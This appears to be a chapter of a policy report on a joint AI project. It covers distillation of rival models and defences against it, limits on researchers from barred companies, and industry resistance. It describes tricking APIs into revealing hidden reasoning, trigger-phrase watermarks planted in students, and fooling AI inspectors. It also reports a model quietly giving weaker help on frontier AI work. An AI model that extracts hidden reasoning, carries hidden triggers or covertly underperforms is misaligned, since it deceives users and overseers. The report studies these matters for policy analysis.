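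Copying a rival's model this way usually isn't possible, because commercial APIs don't show the necessary probabilities, as Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. The copier gets only text. It sends questions to the teacher, saves the answers, and trains the student to predict them token by token. If the teacher answered "Canberra", the loss for that token would be

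loss = −ln q(Canberra) = −ln 0.50 ≈ 0.69,

and the student would learn nothing about Sydney. The total loss is the sum of this quantity over every token in every saved answer. Pretraining uses the same calculation on text from the web.

Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are much more useful, because the student can learn the steps as well as the result. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of getting around its safeguards to obtain reasoning that the API normally hides. Lambert suspects that Google started hiding Gemini's reasoning because it feared distillation.

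The teacher can also grade the student's work. The student attempts a task many times, the teacher scores each attempt against a list of criteria, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring attempts more common. The student doesn't train on the teacher's words. Grading is most useful for work that a program can't check, such as a legal memo.

AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. They also distill one another's models. According to Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Elon Musk testified in a 2026 trial that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally do this.

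### The campaigns that Anthropic found

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against criteria, and answers to politically sensitive questions that Chinese censors would accept |
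| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, and interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use over long tasks |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek for about one per cent.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the three got access through resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. Accounts in the three campaigns averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic instead looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing, and tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt.

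Anthropic caught MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A joint project should therefore expect copiers to start on each new model almost as soon as it goes on sale.

Anthropic said it had identified all three companies with high confidence, mostly from network addresses and data attached to the requests. It had announced no lawsuits by the next day, when *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described a sceptical public reaction. Critics pointed out that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it downloaded pirated books for training. The settlement makes Anthropic less sympathetic, but has little bearing on whether the campaigns happened.

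Google and OpenAI made similar complaints. Google reported a campaign that sent more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, and OpenAI sent Congress a memo about DeepSeek, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that in September three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since 2024. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and described distillation as a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

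### How much copying helps

Anthropic argues that these laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and therefore does not prove that export controls on chips have failed. Anthropic has long supported those controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

The White House took a similar position on 23 April in a memorandum, NSTM-4. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported his claim that copying lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. But he conceded that the copies don't reproduce the originals' full performance, according to Asia Times.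 The government promised to share intelligence with American companies and explore ways to punish the copiers, but the memorandum imposed no sanctions, The Next Web reported.

In September the security agencies went further, calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second House committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

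Lambert thinks the evidence supports a more modest claim. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he puts Moonshot's and MiniMax's combined total at 150 to 400 billion tokens, which could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. For comparison, Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, used about 20 billion tokens at that stage.

Lambert's main reason for doubt is that the best models now depend on reinforcement learning. Most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into the model's own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert writes that copied answers are most useful for getting a model started in a new field, such as research-level physics. The developer then has to generate and filter more data and do a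 lot of reinforcement learning. He adds that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, because its answers can be hard to fit into the student's training.

Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, makes a similar argument, noting that DeepSeek trained one version of its R1 reasoning model from a pretrained model using reinforcement learning alone, without example answers. That version was less efficient and behaved a little oddly, but it worked. Millidge also notes that American companies pay human experts billions of dollars for worked solutions. If Chinese developers lost access to American models, they could hire experts at home, though it would be slower and more expensive. Zyphra also trains on other models' outputs, so Millidge has an interest in the outcome too.

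People also disagree about whether distillation contributed to particular models. In July Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). He didn't give his evidence in the statement. Lambert thinks the timing makes it unlikely that Fable had any effect on K3. Anthropic switched Fable off for 18 days from 12 June, and Moonshot launched K3 within about three weeks of Fable's return, which left little time to collect answers and train on them.

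Lambert and Millidge are more convincing about how developers train models today, at least in maths and coding, where a program can check the student's attempts. Their argument is weaker for tasks with no automatic check. A strong model could be useful as a grader for these tasks, though Lambert says such grading is messy and the best models cost too much to use this way.

However, distillation could be more valuable under a joint project than it is now. Lambert thinks it helps most when a student enters a field where the teacher is far ahead. If the project had a two-year lead, its models would be far ahead of outsiders' models in many more fields.

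### Detection and identity checks

A supplier can try to detect copying, check who its customers are, or change what its model sends them. Anthropic does all three. Its software looks for unusual patterns in requests, and the company shares what it finds with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. One prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst is harmless, but tens of thousands of similar prompts from hundreds of coordinated accounts are suspicious.

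Identity checks make fraudulent accounts harder to open. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the routes that copiers exploited most. But a copier that can buy records of other people's conversations with the model doesn't need an account. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers this route harder to block. The House Homeland Security Committee also found that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models.

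### Changing or withholding the answers

Some suppliers hide their models' reasoning. Anthropic encrypts it, and in the autumn of 2026 it added a rule called preserved thinking to stop customers from tricking the model into revealing it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now rejects a request if the customer has changed the earlier part of the conversation that the reasoning depends on. The rule covers all API accounts that use Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, and accounts opened since 31 August that use several other models.

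This may also force honest developers to rewrite apps that shorten long conversations or change the available tools partway through. They can let the API drop the affected reasoning instead, but the model then continues without it and may use many more tokens.

A supplier can also alter the text itself. To test several ways of doing this, Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, used Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, as the teacher and the even smaller Qwen2.5-7B as the student. The teacher answered 10,000 prompts: 3,000 in maths, 3,000 in coding and 4,000 on general tasks. Jiang then applied nine versions of three kinds of defence to the same answers:

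- rewording them
- replacing some with plausible wrong ones
- cutting them short or removing the reasoning

Jiang trained a student on each set and tested it on 500 maths problems, 164 programming problems and 80 conversations, which a model marked out of ten. To measure the harm to honest users, Jiang ran the same tests on the teacher's altered answers.

| Defence | Student's maths | Student's coding | Student's conversation | Average fall in teacher's own scores |
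|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Heavy rewording | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 10% |
| Answers cut to 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 5% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31% |

Removing the reasoning was the only defence that made a large difference, and only in maths. In the other 26 comparisons, the student kept at least 93% of the score it would have had without the defence. The defences had especially little effect in coding, perhaps because a working program already shows how to solve the problem.

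When the reasoning was removed, the teacher's own maths score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. This is a bit odd, because cutting out the steps after the model has finished shouldn't change its final answer. The procedure probably lost or garbled some answers. If so, the test overstates the harm to honest users, and perhaps also the protection against distillation, because the student trained on the damaged answers.

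Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, got much better results by rewriting the reasoning specifically to make it hard to learn from. A second model rewrites each reasoning trace, keeping the meaning and the final answer. To find the best instructions for it, the researchers had a model propose candidates, trained trial students on the rewritten traces, and favoured the instructions that lowered the students' performance most. Students trained on traces rewritten with the final instructions scored below 20% on both school and competition maths. Compared with training on the original traces, the method reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3%.

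The rewriting model corrected some of the teacher's mistakes, which raised the teacher's own accuracy by about 3% on school maths and 22% on competition maths. This isn't surprising, since the rewriter had about 120 billion weights and the teacher had 7 billion. A joint project couldn't expect the same benefit, because it would have no stronger model to rewrite its best model's answers. The tests also covered only small students that trained on text, not ones that learned through reinforcement learning.

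Ma and colleagues also used the rewriting to add a watermark, a hidden pairing of a trigger phrase and a response, to 10% of the traces. Student models trained on these traces tended to give that response when a tester used the trigger. Using 20 test questions, the researchers detected the watermark in at least 99% of trials with each of three models, with false alarms in at most 2%. A watermark could give a government evidence for sanctions, though it doesn't prevent copying.

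Defences generally look weaker against copiers who adapt to them. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) argue that any verdict on a defence depends on how capable the tester assumes the copier to be.

A supplier could spare honest customers by altering answers only for accounts it suspects of copying. CISA, one of the three security agencies, recommends this, according to AFCEA. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes a version that changes the style of the model's reasoning for suspected accounts and sends everyone else the normal answer. The method takes little extra computing but assumes that the supplier already knows who the copiers are. An honest customer flagged by mistake would get odd answers without knowing why.

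Customers dislike hidden changes. In June 2026 Anthropic's documentation revealed that its newest models would, without telling users, give less effective help with developing frontier AI. According to Willison (2026), the company apologised after an outcry and said it would make the restriction visible. A government-owned monopoly that did the same in secret would probably face even more suspicion.

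### What the law can do

Copyright gives a supplier little protection against distillation. Sokhansanj points out that someone who distills a model never gets its code, the part that copyright could most plausibly protect. American law doesn't accept an AI system as an author, so the supplier usually has no copyright in the model's answers. Patents offer no better protection, because training on a model's answers doesn't by itself copy a patented method.

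Trade secret law protects information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Anyone with an account can see a model's ordinary answers, so they are hardly secret. The best argument for a trade secret claim is that a copier with thousands of fraudulent accounts learns things that no normal customer could. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a US appeals court allowed a trade secret claim over the mass collection of insurance quotes from a website, but that case involved a private database and alleged copying of code. Sokhansanj thinks a claim over distillation would very probably fail under current law. It would be stronger if the copier had obtained the model's full hidden reasoning.

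Contract law is simpler, because suppliers' terms of service often forbid using their models to train competitors. A supplier can close a violator's account and could in principle sue. But a lawsuit isn't much use against a foreign company that signed up under a false name, and the terms don't bind somebody who bought saved conversations from a third party.

American computer-crime law may apply to how copiers get access. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren*, breaking a website's terms generally does not violate that law. Getting around a ban with false accounts might, and an appeals court has upheld convictions of people who used others' login details to get records from a state website. Sokhansanj would therefore target fraudulent access and let companies share information about it, without giving them new rights over their models' outputs. This approach seems right for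 today's market, because new property rights would restrict small companies and universities that distil models for ordinary reasons and give the leading companies more control over the competition.

Congress is considering two main proposals. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would require the government to assess distillation attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). A House committee approved it on 22 April, but in mid-November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it. The AI Cyber Defense Act, which two House members proposed in October, would have the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance for companies. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and separate it from normal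 sharing among open-model developers, according to Johnson (2026) in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, and this may be the hardest part.

The US government can already restrict trade with foreign companies, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in July to sanction models built on stolen technology, according to Quartz (2026). But *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government hadn't put any Chinese developer on its main trade blacklist, the Entity List, for distillation. One reason may be that China has threatened countermeasures.

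### What a joint project could do

A compute threshold wouldn't stop most distillation. By the earlier rule of thumb of 6 operations per weight for each token, a student with 100 billion weights could train on all 400 billion tokens in Lambert's upper estimate with

6 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^11 = 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI would both allow outside developers to distill the project's models. The MIRI draft would forbid it if the student model existed before the treaty, because the draft limits further training of pre-treaty models to 10^23 FLOP.

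High prices wouldn't stop distillation either. At $10 per million tokens, 400 billion tokens would cost $4 million, and even at ten times that price they would cost much less than a frontier training run. The increase would hurt ordinary app makers far more than distillers.

The project could keep its best model to itself and sell an older one. If it had a two-year lead and sold only models that were at least a year old, outsiders who copied them perfectly would still be a year behind. This is the most reliable defence, because outsiders can't train on the best model's answers without seeing them.

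Users would have to wait a year for better medical advice or coding tools. The project would also lose money. In the earlier pricing example, people paid 9 for a task done with the project's best model and 6 for one done with an old open model. If they would pay only 7 for the year-old model, app makers would pay at most 7 − 2 − 2 = 3 for access. The project spent 3 on running its model in the price-squeeze example, so it would have nothing left for training. Under Intelsat for AGI, access to the project's models is also a reward for countries that follow the rules, and an older model is a weaker reward.

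Checking every customer's identity would let the project sell its best model more widely, because copiers would need real people or companies to front for them, which is harder than opening 24,000 fake accounts. But app makers would have to check their own users as well, or copiers could work through the apps. People without the right documents would lose access, and foreign customers would have to give personal details to a body that the US government largely controls.

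The project would still need detection software, and at this scale even very accurate software wrongly flags many honest users. Suppose the project had 900 million honest users, about as many people as used ChatGPT in February, and 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Software that caught every fraudulent account and wrongly flagged one honest user in a thousand would flag 900,000 honest users, so about 97% of its flags would be wrong.

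Members could also agree to ban unauthorised distillation of the project's models and punish companies that did it. The US government has already told its diplomats to raise the issue with other countries, according to TechRadar. The Intelsat for AGI draft doesn't list distillation among the reasons a country can lose its good standing, though members might try to treat a large distillation campaign as an attack. A ban would be easiest to enforce under the MIRI draft, because developers would have to submit their training data for any run above 10^22 FLOP, and inspectors could search it for answers copied from the project's models.

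A broad ban would hurt people who distil models for harmless reasons, such as a hospital that wants a small model to run on its own computers. It could also catch developers who train on AI-written text by accident, since the web already contains a lot of it. The rule would need to cover only deliberate, large-scale copying.

The project should probably sell an older model to almost anyone, but its best model only to verified customers with a good reason to use it. It should be strictest with abilities that would speed up outsiders' own AI research. A ban by member countries would add little unless China joined, because all six companies the American agencies accused are Chinese.

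## Restrictions on researchers from barred companies

A ban on distillation would protect the outputs of the project's models, but the barred companies' researchers would still know how to build models. A researcher who leaves a closed laboratory remembers which training methods worked and which failed, and a limit on training runs wouldn't remove that knowledge. Some plans would therefore restrict researchers as well as chips.

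### Why a training limit leaves know-how free

A FLOP limit caps the size of a run, but the effective compute of a run at the cap keeps growing as researchers find better algorithms. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments would probably need some limits on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months.

Finding better algorithms often takes little hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an earlier estimate by Barnett that around half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP, to develop. The MIRI draft would let anyone keep sixteen chips, which could do that much computing in about 17 hours. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

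Many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in large ones, though. A secret team could collect promising ideas using a few chips, but it would need a larger, more visible site to confirm them.

Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Suppose progress fell in proportion to effort. If algorithms now triple the value of compute each year, and f is the fraction of effort that remains, a tenfold gain would take

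t = ln 10 / (f × ln 3) years.

A tenfold gain would take about two years at today's effort and 21 years at a tenth of it. Progress would probably fall by less than effort, because the remaining researchers would try the best ideas first. If progress fell only with the square root of effort, the same gain would take between six and seven years at a tenth of today's effort. Even then, officials would not have to lower the training limit sharply every year.

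### Five kinds of restriction

| Measure | What it means for the researcher | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy duty | May not pass on what they learned | MAGIC, American nuclear law |
| Non-compete term | May not do similar work for someone else after leaving | MAGIC |
| Banned topic | May not do certain research for anyone | MIRI draft |
| Limit on travel or foreign employment | May not leave the country, or needs a licence to share methods with foreigners | China's exit bans, American export law |
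| Paid alternative | Gets money for doing other work | The centre for former Soviet weapons scientists |

Some of these restrictions come from contracts and others from laws. The difference matters when a company closes because an employer can waive a contractual restriction, and a barred company might do so.

### Secrecy and non-competes

Hausenloy and colleagues propose that MAGIC's scientists sign strict non-disclosure agreements, with prison as a possible penalty for breaking them. Non-compete clauses would keep them out of similar AI projects after they left. The scientists would also accept background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and each would see only part of the work.

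These terms would bind the project's own staff, but the plan has nothing similar for people at the companies it would bar. An OpenAI researcher whom MAGIC didn't hire would owe secrecy only to OpenAI. The company could sue a researcher who took its trade secrets elsewhere, but once it could no longer use them for frontier training, it would have less reason to sue and might prefer to publish its methods.

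Non-competes have a further problem in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based. California's *Business and Professions Code Section 16600* (2024) voids a contract to the extent that it keeps someone out of a "lawful profession, trade, or business", with a few exceptions. Courts must apply this to employment non-competes "no matter how narrowly tailored". According to the law firm Haynes Boone's *California Doubles Down on Its Non-Compete Prohibition*, an employer may not try to enforce a void non-compete even if the employee signed it while working in another state.

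A scientist who left the project and moved to San Francisco could therefore probably ignore the clause, unless Congress overrode the state's rule. The rule protects only "lawful" work, so it wouldn't cover frontier training outside the project if a federal law made that a crime, but the clause would then add little to the criminal law. The clause would matter most for legal work, such as training a model just below the 10^27 FLOP limit in Intelsat for AGI, and California's rule would protect those jobs.

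### Banning topics

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, goes further because it binds everyone in the member countries, whatever they have signed. It would restrict research into much better training methods for general-purpose models and into training across scattered sites that inspectors don't monitor. Members also couldn't fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research.

A Research Controls division would classify restricted research as either controlled, which could continue under monitoring, or prohibited, which would have to stop. The division could move the boundary as the field changed, which would help officials but make it hard for researchers to plan their careers.

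Restrictions on research could affect a barred company even if it had given up frontier training. Scher and colleagues count better methods for running trained models as algorithmic progress. A company that depended on its old models would have a strong incentive to run them more cheaply, and its engineers might need clearance to work on that.

Penalties would have to be strong enough to deter people, and Scher thinks they could plausibly include prison. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence at humanity's expense as a crime against humanity.

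The plan depends on having few people to watch. Scher and colleagues estimated the number by counting the people credited on six well-known models, including 470 for GPT-5 and 1,135 for Gemini 1.5. The total was 2,708, which they raised to about 5,000 to allow for companies that don't publish such lists. But around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, about a million work for the most relevant chip companies, and millions more have basic AI skills. Officials could plausibly interview 5,000 people a year, but they would have to choose whom to interview from a group of 70,000.

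American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, and the researcher's own government could oversee them. Members would also track where these researchers worked and place auditors inside some former AI companies. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum, and non-disclosure agreements couldn't stop them from reporting violations.

### Which checks would work

Scher's June 2026 paper lists 28 ways to verify such a ban and doesn't take a position on which research governments should ban. It keeps the draft treaty's split between controlled and banned research. An organisation whose permitted work resembles banned work would count as high-risk. OpenAI would be one, because it could keep serving its existing models and would still have the staff and equipment for frontier research.

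Eight of the checks are for finding covert projects, twelve are for known high-risk organisations, five are for monitored chips, and three aim to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading.

Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the best ways to find a secret project. An American programme for reporting securities fraud gives informants 10–30% of the money officials collect and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. A similar reward could tempt a junior engineer with doubts about a secret project to report it. Scher is less keen on polygraphs, because scientists haven't established that they are reliable, though a weak signal might still prompt a closer look.

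For a known company such as OpenAI, Scher prefers automated checks. An AI system would read the company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and tell inspectors only about possible violations, so the company could keep most of its trade secrets. But inspectors would need proof that the system had reviewed all the code, and the company might try to trick it. More familiar options include resident auditors, which American nuclear plants have had since 1978, and statements from at least five employees in different divisions that no banned research is going on. Scher thinks such statements would do little against a company that was very good at cheating.

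Inspectors can detect secret research without finding the hardware used for it, because turning the research into a strong model requires large-scale training. Suppose a former employee of a barred company invents a better algorithm on eight hidden chips. To train a strong model with it, he needs far more computing power, and the treaty requires all large clusters to be monitored. When he submits his training code for approval, inspectors compare its methods with those already known and find one that nobody has published.

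This would work only while a good model still needed a big cluster. It would also fail if a government hid a large data centre, which Scher calls the most difficult challenge. Barnett adds that a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may also keep them out of its classified research. Recruiting would be harder to hide, since other countries would notice if several famous researchers stopped publishing and changed jobs at once.

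Whistleblower schemes and interviews could start quickly, but much of the chip monitoring still needs years of engineering, so the early months of a ban would depend heavily on watching people.

### Nuclear secrets and the First Amendment

American nuclear law already restricts ideas. The Atomic Energy Act defines "restricted data" as all data about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing nuclear material, or using that material for energy, unless officials have declassified it. This includes a bomb design that a private physicist works out at home. Under the U.S. Code section *Communication of Restricted Data*, disclosing such data can bring up to ten years in prison if the person had reason to believe it would harm the United States or help another country, and up to life if they intended this.

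The main test came in 1979, when a small magazine, The Progressive, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had used only unclassified sources. The government sued, and in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin blocked the article. He conceded that it probably wasn't a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends in developing a bomb. He also relied on a "disparity of risk", since wrongly ruling against the magazine would damage free speech, while wrongly ruling against the government could lead to nuclear war.

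Physicists at a government laboratory then wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. Officials classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, another letter disclosed the secret and the government gave up, an appeals court cancelled the injunction, and the magazine published the article in November. The ban had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the case left the constitutional question open.

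Congress would probably have to write a similar law for AI methods, because Warren relied partly on a specific statute. The danger would be harder to prove than a hydrogen bomb's, because experts disagree about what the next training method would make possible. Secrecy would probably also delay others for less time. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test, but AI developers copied OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. A ban that delayed a method by six months might still help a project with a short lead.

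Code raises the further question of whether it counts as protected speech, because people can both read it and run it. Until 1996 American arms-export rules restricted encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that his source code was protected speech and that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained it, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

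But protected speech can still be regulated. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order that stopped a website from posting software that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. An AI researcher's essay on a training method looks more like Bernstein's case, while a finished set of weights looks more like the DVD software, since people don't read weights to learn what their author thinks. Training code falls somewhere between, and a company challenging a ban would choose the most readable example.

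### Leaving the country or taking the money

A researcher who emigrates may escape the ban, because the MIRI draft requires each government to stop prohibited research within its own jurisdiction. Barnett lists relocation to an uncooperative country among the ways that interviews and tracking could fail. Beijing stopped the founders of Manus from leaving China, but democracies rarely do this to people who haven't been charged with a crime. They would be more likely to rely on export licences, which don't control where a researcher lives.

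Paying researchers to stay is gentler than restricting them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its weapons scientists would go to work for countries seeking nuclear weapons. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. The centre started work in 1994 and paid the scientists for civilian research. By 2013 it had spent over $860 million on about 2,760 projects with some 74,000 participants, according to the National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013). The ISTC's later *Fact Sheet* puts its total funding above $1.6 billion.

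The 2013 figures come to about $11,600 per participant. According to a National Academies report from the 1990s, a mid-level Russian researcher earned roughly $100 a month, so a modest grant could change someone's life. But the number of participants doesn't show how many gave up weapons work. According to a 1996 National Academies assessment, most of them still worked at weapons institutes and might be spending part of their time on weapons.

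A scheme for AI researchers would cost much more per person. Paying 5,000 people $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion, less than 1% of what America's biggest technology companies are spending in 2026. Most researchers wouldn't need the money, because they could earn good salaries building permitted products. But a flat payment might not keep the few hundred whom a foreign government might offer far more. The project could hire some of them and use their knowledge. Anyone else who took the money should probably have to leave any company that still had large clusters and old weights. Otherwise officials would repeat the Moscow centre's problem.

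### The civil-liberties objection

Under the strictest version of these plans, governments would question people, follow their careers and read their work files because of their skills, though most would never have broken a rule. A ban on teaching and publishing could also apply to university lecturers who had never worked for a frontier company. Scher warns that officials could misuse the checks for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that even well-meaning officials could damage research that should be legal.

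Scher and colleagues reply that the current course has a much greater risk of authoritarianism, because one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. They point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear sites and restricts nuclear publications. They would reduce the danger by sharing control among several countries, defining the powers narrowly and making their use transparent.

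This is a reasonable answer if the choice is between the treaty and an uncontrolled race to superintelligence, but it is weaker as a defence of a joint project. The MIRI draft would stop everyone from building more powerful AI, while a joint project would keep building it and monitor the people best able to criticise or compete with the project. Having each government oversee interviews with its own researchers also doesn't help those who fear their own government. At a minimum, a researcher should be able to get a quick ruling on whether a topic is banned and appeal to someone outside the project.

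### When AI systems do the research

All five measures depend on the knowledge being in people's heads. If AI systems can do most of the research, a rival won't need to hire the barred company's staff. Scher writes that most AI research needs both experts and compute today, but would then need only compute. Interviews and payments would do little to stop someone from copying an AI system that does research, since it can be copied as a file, and smaller models might run on home computers.

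Officials would have to monitor what models do. Scher suggests software that reads users' requests and the models' answers for signs of banned research, or chips that run only approved models. People would object less to monitoring AI researchers than to monitoring human ones. But the software would also read customers' requests, and it could cover only the chips that officials had found. Running a model takes so few chips that a small hidden site could matter a lot.

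A government could also try to keep developers from building such models. Scher mentions a rule that would limit code to 5% of a model's training data and require the model to score low on tests of AI research. But the rule would come late, because developers already report large productivity gains from the models they have.

Restrictions on researchers would therefore work best if they began before AI systems could do the researchers' work. If the project started after that, its members would gain more by controlling chips and model weights, and would have a much weaker justification for monitoring researchers.

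## Political and legal resistance by excluded companies and investors

Companies and researchers who objected to a joint project's rules could also lobby against the project before governments agreed to it and challenge it in court afterwards. Their investors would have strong reasons to help.

### Who would fight

The company that won the development contract would probably lobby for the ban, because it would benefit if its rivals' customers had fewer suppliers to choose from. A cloud company that ran the project's data centres might do the same. The strongest opponents would be companies with large frontier programmes and no place in the project, along with the investors who had bought their shares expecting better models.

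Executives may be easier to win over than shareholders. In *AI 2027*, the heads of the five closed companies settle for places in the winning project, but those places do not benefit the companies' shareholders.

Under Intelsat for AGI, several companies would compete for one contract. Until the members chose a winner, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each hope to get it, and might not want to offend the governments making the choice. The losers might start fighting only after the treaty was law and much harder to undo. A careful company would therefore bargain early for a guaranteed payment to whoever lost.

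### The price of a settlement

An excluded company has to compare what governments offer it with what it could expect from a fight. Ignoring delay for the moment, it should accept if

B > p × V − C

where B is the value of the whole offer (cash, shares in the project, access to its model, jobs for staff), p is the company's chance of winning, V is what it would be worth if it stayed free to train, and C is the cost of the fight.

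Suppose the company would be worth $500 billion if it stayed free, has a 20% chance of winning, and would spend $2 billion on lawyers and lobbying. It should turn down any offer below 0.2 × $500 billion − $2 billion = $98 billion.

The value of fighting a ban in court depends heavily on whether the ban applies during the case. If a judge suspends it, the company keeps training and selling models. Suppose this brings in $20 billion a year that the company would have lost by settling, and the case takes two years. Fighting is then worth another $40 billion. If the ban stays in force, the company falls behind, and its freedom to operate may be worth only half as much by the time it wins.

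| Situation | Calculation ($ billion) | Lowest acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ruling | 0.2 × 500 − 2 | $98 billion |
| Two-year case, ban suspended | 0.2 × 500 − 2 + 40 | $138 billion |
| Two-year case, ban in force | 0.2 × 250 − 2 | $48 billion |
| Two-year case, ban suspended, no chance of winning | 0 − 2 + 40 | $38 billion |

The last row shows why a company might bring a case it expects to lose. The suspension also harms the project, because the project's lead shrinks while the company trains models.

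Governments could pay less by settling with companies one at a time. If five companies fighting together have a 20% chance of winning and a single company has only 5%, the last one left would accept anything above 0.05 × 500 − 2 = $23 billion, assuming an immediate ruling. Each company would know this, so the first good offer might start a rush to settle.

Disagreement about the odds makes a settlement much less likely. A company that puts its chances of winning at 40% will want $198 billion. Officials who put them at 20% will think the claim is worth half that, and the two sides will probably end up in court.

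### Campaign money

AI companies and their investors already spend heavily on American elections, mostly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The two biggest AI networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). An OpenAI executive and OpenAI's investors supplied much of Leading the Future's money. Super PACs with such backers want to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push for them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). Public First wants more regulation.

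About 42% of the primary money, $21.3 million, went toward supporting or opposing one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's state legislature. Bores lost in June, though he told Sledge that the money had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million and had $34 million left. Most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, including the super PACs' biggest bet, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). This is weak evidence that AI money backfires, because Democrats did well generally that night. The Bores race is probably better evidence of what the money can do, though it is only one race.

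These sums are tiny compared with what an excluded company would have at stake. In the example above, another $5 billion of political spending, nearly a hundred times what the two networks spent in the primaries, would pay for itself if it raised the company's chance of winning by one percentage point. But the contractor could also spend heavily on the other side, as rival networks did over Bores, and voters who distrust AI companies might not listen to either.

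### The China argument

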